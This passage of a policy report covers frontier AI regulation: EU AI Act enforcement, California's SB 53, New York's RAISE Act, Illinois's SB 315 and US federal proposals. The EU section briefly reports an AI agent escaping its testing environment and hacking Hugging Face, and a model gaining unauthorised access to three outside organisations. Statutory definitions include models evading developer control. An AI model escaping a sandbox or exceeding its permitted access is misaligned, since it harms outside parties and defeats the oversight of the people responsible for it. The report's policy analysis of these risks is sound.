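Meta signed none of the Code's three chapters. It is still bound by Article 55, which, as METR points out, requires companies outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Meta does not have to write a safety and security framework, but without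 something similar it would struggle to show that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It can argue for other methods, but it will not know in advance whether the Commission will accept them.

Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which also commits the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years. A company that withdrew would still have its duties under the Act, like Meta, which declined to sign the Code.

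### A year of dialogue

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about their assessments and safeguards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice". It says they will continue after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

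During that year, companies could delay giving the AI Office access to their models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. Anthropic had signed the Code, so signing did not guarantee officials prompt access to a model that worried them.

The Commission also changed the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that formed part of the EU's effort to simplify its digital laws. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The delay did not apply to general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office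 Actually Have?*, written before legislators had finished the package, noted that the proposed postponement did not cover the enforcement powers over these models. The four duties in Article 55 stayed in place, and enforcement began on the original date.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. A further regulation, which followed on 10 August, governs how companies give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond before being fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations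 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored use of their models after release. The Code covers all of these subjects, so a signatory that had kept proper records should have had most of the answers ready.

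Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Probably far fewer had to answer questions about safety, although Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked recent safety incidents with requests sent to "dozens" of companies.

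Two of those incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

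In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, as the August round had, and may have been part of that round. As it had announced, the AI Office tried dialogue before using its formal powers.

#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

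Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes its testing environment. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, so a company could argue that Article 55 does not cover a model still under test. However, Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that come from a model's development, and the Code requires signatories to assess risk both before and after release. The exclusion would also do little to help a company whose model was already on sale.

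Whether the Act applies to a model before its release affects how much of a company's framework the Commission can enforce. Under the Code, a company promises to stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable. If the Act applies only from release, the promise to stop development has little legal force, however precisely the company words it.

#### Whether the AI Office can judge what it receives

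The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the Code had called for 100 in that unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the review that scored the companies' policies before the Bletchley summit.

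The chairs also feared that the workload would grow, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption, so that officials could focus on the most advanced models.

On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine, restriction or recall under its new powers, or said publicly whether it had found any company's framework inadequate. Companies send their full frameworks and reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have pressed a company to tighten a risk tier or accepted its framework as written.

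## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, 2024 to 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead a report on how California should govern frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. The group took no position on any bill, but three weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around its recommendations. SB 53 became the first US law to require frontier AI safety policies, and New York and Illinois later adopted laws that closely resemble it.

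### The case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dilemma described by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. The report recommends laws that produce evidence. Companies would publish what they know about the risks of their models, outsiders would check those claims, and a public body would collect reports of accidents. The report calls this "trust but verify". A government should draw on developers' knowledge because they understand their models better than anyone else, but it shouldn't simply take their word, because they also profit from the models.

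Newsom had asked in his veto message for rules based on empirical evidence. The working group read that request broadly, counting historical comparison, modelling and adversarial testing as evidence alongside harm that people have already suffered. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The evidence of actual harm from AI concerns problems such as scams, biased decisions and faked sexual images, so the report could hardly have supported rules about biological weapons if the group had read "evidence" more narrowly.

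Much of the argument rests on three histories, including that of the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single mild line that the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger one. Weaker federal rules also displaced stricter state ones. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose their internal research on risk, but that disclosure alone is not enough, because the tobacco companies misled the public even after independent studies had appeared.

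The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the oil industry to argue for outside checks. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Independent assessment could have given governments the same information decades earlier.

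The third history, of the internet, is about timing. The internet's early designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in 1976, and in 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to fix.

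The working group also used seat belts as an example of regulation that an industry had adapted to without much trouble. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, although carmakers opposed the rule. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year, and cars remain affordable.

These comparisons are selective. The tobacco and oil companies sold products that turned out to be very harmful, so their histories can't show how often disclosure rules burden an industry needlessly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have different motives, and several have publicised alarming test results. The histories better support the modest claim that a company with damaging findings has a financial reason to hide them. That is enough to justify a duty to disclose, but not to settle how strict it should be.

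### What the report said about company safety policies

Bommasani and colleagues noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks with thresholds that were supposed to trigger action. They wrote that it was too early to know whether these frameworks would lead to real accountability. They wanted the law to give developers a reason to write such frameworks and keep the promises in them, particularly where competition gave them reasons not to.

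They also found a gap in whistleblower law. Most such laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports.

The companies' policies also supplied some of the report's best evidence. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI expected its models to cross its "high" threshold for biological risk soon, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks. The working group could cite these findings only because the companies had set thresholds and announced when their models came close to them.

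Other disclosures were less complete. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average scores were 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted more transparency about safety practices, security and pre-release testing, including how long outside testers had access to a model and whether the developer paid them. They also favoured a "safe harbor" for independent researchers, because some companies can, under their terms of service, ban or sue people who probe their models for flaws.

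A US law that compels a company to publish something may violate the company's constitutional right to free speech, and courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test result fits that description better than a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. US legislatures therefore have a reason, which the EU doesn't have, to ask companies to describe what they do rather than defend it.

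### How SB 53 changed during 2025

When the California Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, by 37 votes to none, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 8 July, Wiener added a requirement that developers publish a safety policy. He ended one message announcing the change with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill did not make developers liable for harm their models caused, and it had no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

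Wiener accepted further amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July. The committee had noticed that, in the passages the working group quoted, Google and OpenAI described risk in terms of thresholds, whereas the bill mainly covered testing procedures. It proposed that companies disclose their thresholds, partly so that outside experts could test a model against them. The legislature thus made it compulsory to disclose capability thresholds, which the companies had invented voluntarily and the working group had used as evidence.

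The committee also added a yearly independent audit. It cited the working group's call for third-party assessment and New York's RAISE Act, which it understood would require audits. Developers would have had until 2030 to comply, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, a much narrower task than the independent risk assessment that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them.

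Legislators dropped the audit requirement over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The most important changes affected what outsiders could learn and the penalties for a breach.

| Matter | After the July hearing | Final law |
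|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Yearly revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk from a company's own use of its models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Special whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
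| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

A few changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from harm to more than 100 people in the July text to more than 50 in the final text. The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. Legislators later added "comply with", which removed any doubt that breaking the protocol would be an offence.

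Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups still opposed it in September (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic supported it. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate approved the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

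Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his earlier veto message, in which he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts developers with lower revenues from most of its duties, so it covers fewer companies. The bills differed in the burden they placed on those companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

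### Who has to comply, and with what risks in mind

In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators say that publishing frontier AI frameworks is already an "industry best practice" among major developers, but that some companies' reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient. The law therefore openly makes a voluntary practice compulsory.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the computation used for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue could therefore train a frontier model without needing a framework. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic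 risks, which might require further legislation.

The law defines catastrophic risk in two parts. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
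- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both a certain amount of harm and certain kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum presents them as alternatives. Requiring both leaves out some serious cases. If criminals used a model to plan an attack on a power grid but directed every step themselves, the damage would not count, however large, because people supervised the model. The July draft would have covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack". It also covered harm from a connected series of acts, whereas the final law considers only single incidents. If a model helped one group carry out ten poisonings that each killed 20 people, no single incident would reach the threshold, despite the 200 deaths in total.

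### What the framework has to contain

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
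5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

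Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a one-page policy on biological risk, would have to expand the policy to cover autonomous crime and loss of control, explain its approach to outside testing and describe how it handles incidents. But it could keep its threshold of "significant help", because the law sets no standard for thresholds. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, Larkfield could satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it rarely uses third parties.

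Under SB 53, Larkfield must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could raise its threshold from "twice as many" successful novices to "five times as many" on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and tell the public about the change on 31 March. Nobody has the power under SB 53 to reject the justification. SB 1047 would have allowed the same 30 days, but Larkfield might later have had to defend the new threshold in court.

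### What the developer reports about each model

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

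Legislators also removed details here between July and September. The July draft required a developer to disclose how long outside testers had the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or what they could say. It also required the developer to explain why it was going ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk. The final law doesn't require developers to disclose how long testers had, so Larkfield can report that an outside evaluator tested its model for biological risk without mentioning that the evaluator had three days.

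Larkfield may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless they are made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule gives the published summaries much of their value. Larkfield can omit that the evaluator had three days, but it breaks the law if it claims the evaluator had three weeks.

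#### Risk inside the company

A model can be dangerous before its release, because developers use their most advanced models internally to write code and carry out research, and a model could evade oversight while only the company's staff had access to it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office.

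These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to see them. The EU's AI Office also receives sensitive documents in confidence, but it can use formal powers to follow up on them. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable powers when a summary raises concerns about a model.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights as such an incident, but the final law counts a theft only if it causes death or injury. If a criminal group stole Larkfield's weights, this law would not require the company to tell the state until the theft had hurt someone.

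### Whistleblowers and fines

Without an audit, the state depends heavily on employees to find out when a company breaks its framework. SB 53 specifically protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

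San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* criticises how far legislators narrowed the whistleblower provisions. Most employees lost their protection, as did contractors, who do some of the testing. For example, an engineer who works on a model's speed and notices a safety problem doesn't qualify for the special rules.

SB 53 and an older law together protect that engineer more than the criticism suggests. As METR explains, California already protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law. SB 53 made it illegal for a company to release a model in violation of its own framework, so the engineer can now report such a release to the authorities with protection. This closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified, at least for breaches of the framework. The engineer is still unprotected when reporting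 a danger that the framework does not mention and that involves no other violation.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or failing to report an incident. The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the full duties cover, and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, but only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state seek fines for violations that have done neither.

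A fine of $1 million will not deter a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model a month early. The law's stronger sanction is probably a public court case in which the Attorney General shows that the company broke a written safety promise. Bringing such a case requires state staff who can read a framework critically. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. That estimate assumed the department would also review incident reports, a job that later went to the Office of Emergency Services.

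### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before SB 53 reached its final form. An early text published by the New York State Senate would have required a large developer to "implement a written safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The version sent to Governor Kathy Hochul resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

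Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass amendments they had negotiated with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She wrote in a memorandum that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted the country's leading technology states to share a "unified benchmark", Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

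The resulting amendment, Senate Bill 8828, repealed and replaced the original text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press found that the amendment was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, and that large parts of it matched SB 53 almost word for word. The newspaper judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect and blamed industry lobbying. MultiState agrees in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that California's text replaced much of the original, but stresses that several important provisions survived.

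The newspaper is right about the core of the law. New York now uses California's definitions of a covered developer and of catastrophic risk, and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models has gone. But New York still asks for more in several places:

- **Detail.** METR reports that a framework has to be more detailed than in California. A company covered by both laws will probably write one framework that meets New York's standard and use it in both states.
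- **Speed.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A regulator.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, will administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can also make rules.
- **Registration and fines.** A summary by BillTrack50 (2026) describes disclosure statements that large developers must file with the office, charges to cover its costs, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

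New York's regulator could matter most in the long run. The office will receive income from the companies it oversees and have some power to write rules. Whether it ever questions the substance of a framework will depend on those rules and the people it hires. California has no equivalent, because legislators dropped the regulator first proposed in SB 1047. California's Attorney General also lost the power to update SB 53's definitions by regulation, so changing them requires a new law.

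### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois law, SB 315, has the same scope as California's and requires the independent audit that California dropped. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have a published framework and must hire an independent auditor every year.

According to METR's description of the audit rules, the auditor must understand frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and make no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material departures and the reasons for them. The auditor also recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal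 controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which may ask to see the rest.

The statute defines the audit as a check of compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to write a framework, follow it and publish certain summaries. It does not require the model to be safe, so an auditor has to check the developer's procedures but not the model's safety.

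Larkfield's test for biological risk could take three forms. In the first, Larkfield promises in its framework to give novices two weeks with the model, but staff give them one afternoon. The auditor who reads the test records will report a material departure. In the second, staff again allow one afternoon, but Larkfield passes the audit because its framework does not say how long the test lasts. In the third, novices get the full two weeks, and four times as many succeed with the model as without it. Because Larkfield's threshold is five times as many, it releases the model without extra safeguards, and the auditor correctly reports that the company followed its framework.

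The audit therefore catches the first kind of failure, which the public would otherwise learn about only from a whistleblower. It also makes the published summaries more trustworthy, since an outsider will have compared them with the underlying records. But it gives a company a reason to leave the length of the test out of its framework, because an auditor can find departures only from what the company has promised. US meat inspectors had the same problem with food-safety plans.

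Limiting the audit to procedure is practical because the auditor needs only the company's own framework and records. Certifying that a model is safe would require an accepted standard of safety, and the evidence to set one for biological weapons does not exist yet. The audit in SB 1047 would also have covered the duty to take reasonable care.

Illinois goes beyond California in two other ways. From 2027 a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The state also amended its general whistleblower law to protect employees who report a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The amendment does not specify whom they have to tell, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press. METR gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours, the same as New York's, citing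 section 15(c) of the statute.

### Further state bills and federal standards

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier AI bills. Two stronger California bills, AB 1 and SB 27, date from December 2026, and neither has become law.

Each additional state law strengthens the companies' complaint that they face a patchwork of rules. California's legislature anticipated part of this complaint by letting developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents in place of the state's. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require reports to California.

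A developer uses this option by notifying the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and a breach of the federal standard counts as a breach of SB 53. If the designated document is only guidance, California could fine a large developer that opted in and then failed to follow it, even though no federal agency could punish that failure. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard later becomes too weak.

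The clause covers only incident reports. A developer that used it would still have to publish a framework, follow it, issue a transparency report with each new model and send the state its summaries of internal risk. Davis Polk describes a similar clause in New York, where the new office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. Under these clauses, both states defer to the federal government only where it has a comparable rule. Congress could, however, preempt state laws without replacing them with anything equivalent.

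## The US federal government, 2023 to 2026

The US federal government regulated frontier AI before any state did, though for less than fifteen months. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Since then, his administration has tested models by agreement with their developers and tried to stop states from regulating the models. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require frontier AI frameworks nationwide and override the state laws.

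### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can demand information from companies for national defence. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to report its training activities and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and how the model had performed in adversarial tests. These included tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

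The order did not require a safety policy or limit what a company could release. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had found that its model quadrupled the number of novices who succeeded, it would have had to report the result but could have released the model the next day. Until the federal standards agency issued guidance on testing, the order covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so Larkfield would have had no result to report if it had not run the test. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

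Although the order is no longer in force, most state bills still use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Negotiators of the EU AI Act also used it as a benchmark but settled on a lower threshold of 10²⁵. CSIS cites estimates that in May 2026 only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, while about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. Developers often keep these figures secret, so the estimates may miss some models. The states thus took their rule about which models to cover from the federal order, and most of what they require of developers from the companies' own policies.

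### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the federal standards agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 but kept the agreements. In 2026 CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which it assesses models' capabilities and their implications for national security before public release.

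These agreements provide an outside check on the model itself, which none of the three state laws requires. But CAISI cannot require access, delay a release or make a company write a safety policy, and a developer that dislikes the testing can stop cooperating.

### Attempts to stop state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no rules of its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to do this for AI by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast and that the moratorium could leave nobody overseeing it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency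 standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The administration then looked for ways to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules obstructed the commission's work. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

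An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on threats of lawsuits and lost federal funding. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the following spring. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress brief recommendations for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state laws the administration considered cumbersome.

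The administration objected more to state regulation than to testing models. CSIS points out that the AI Action Plan also called for a strong system for evaluating AI and for the government to lead in assessing the national security risks of frontier models. Several state bills pursue the same aims. However, the administration had given few details of how it would carry out these parts of the plan.

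### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. In response, the White House considered, for the first time under Trump, a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". This would have put the burden of proof on developers, as Miotti had demanded of scaling policies in 2023.

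The order that Trump signed in early June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their models before release. CSIS sees the retreat from a mandatory review as a sign that the administration still firmly opposed regulation, even though Mythos had shown that its opposition had limits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) likewise noted that week that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Both explanations rest on the administration's general attitude and do not identify which arguments or advisers changed the plan.

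The administration was still willing to compel companies. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that it is a serious problem when the government uses legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI and gives the company no due process. It says Congress should fix this as soon as possible. Under a published rule, a company at least knows beforehand what the government can require.

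### Proposals for a federal duty

In July 2025, a week after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Anthropic made an early proposal for such a rule, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which it offered to legislators at any level of government. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its rules for frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November Amodei published a further plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

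| Proposal | What the developer must produce | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, July 2025 | A published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | The developer certifies its own compliance |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A published framework on ten matters, almost the same as in SB 53 | Licensed outside organisations, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements | An independent auditor every year and, for the largest developers, a licensed organisation at least every six months |
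| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Risk assessments | Outside testers, and evaluators who work inside the company |

Anthropic's framework required the least. It would have made it illegal for companies to lie about their compliance and would have protected whistleblowers, but it would not have required audits. CSIS was surprised that the framework, unlike every other text it compared, had no security measures such as protection of model weights. California's SB 53 soon required more than Anthropic had proposed.

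#### The Great American AI Act

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a framework, in the same words as SB 53. As in SB 53, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that broke its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The draft differs from state law mainly in its audits. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes them as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois requirement. CAISI would license "independent verification organisations", and every large developer would have to hire one. Like an Illinois auditor, the organisation would check whether the developer had followed its framework. It would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a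 model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

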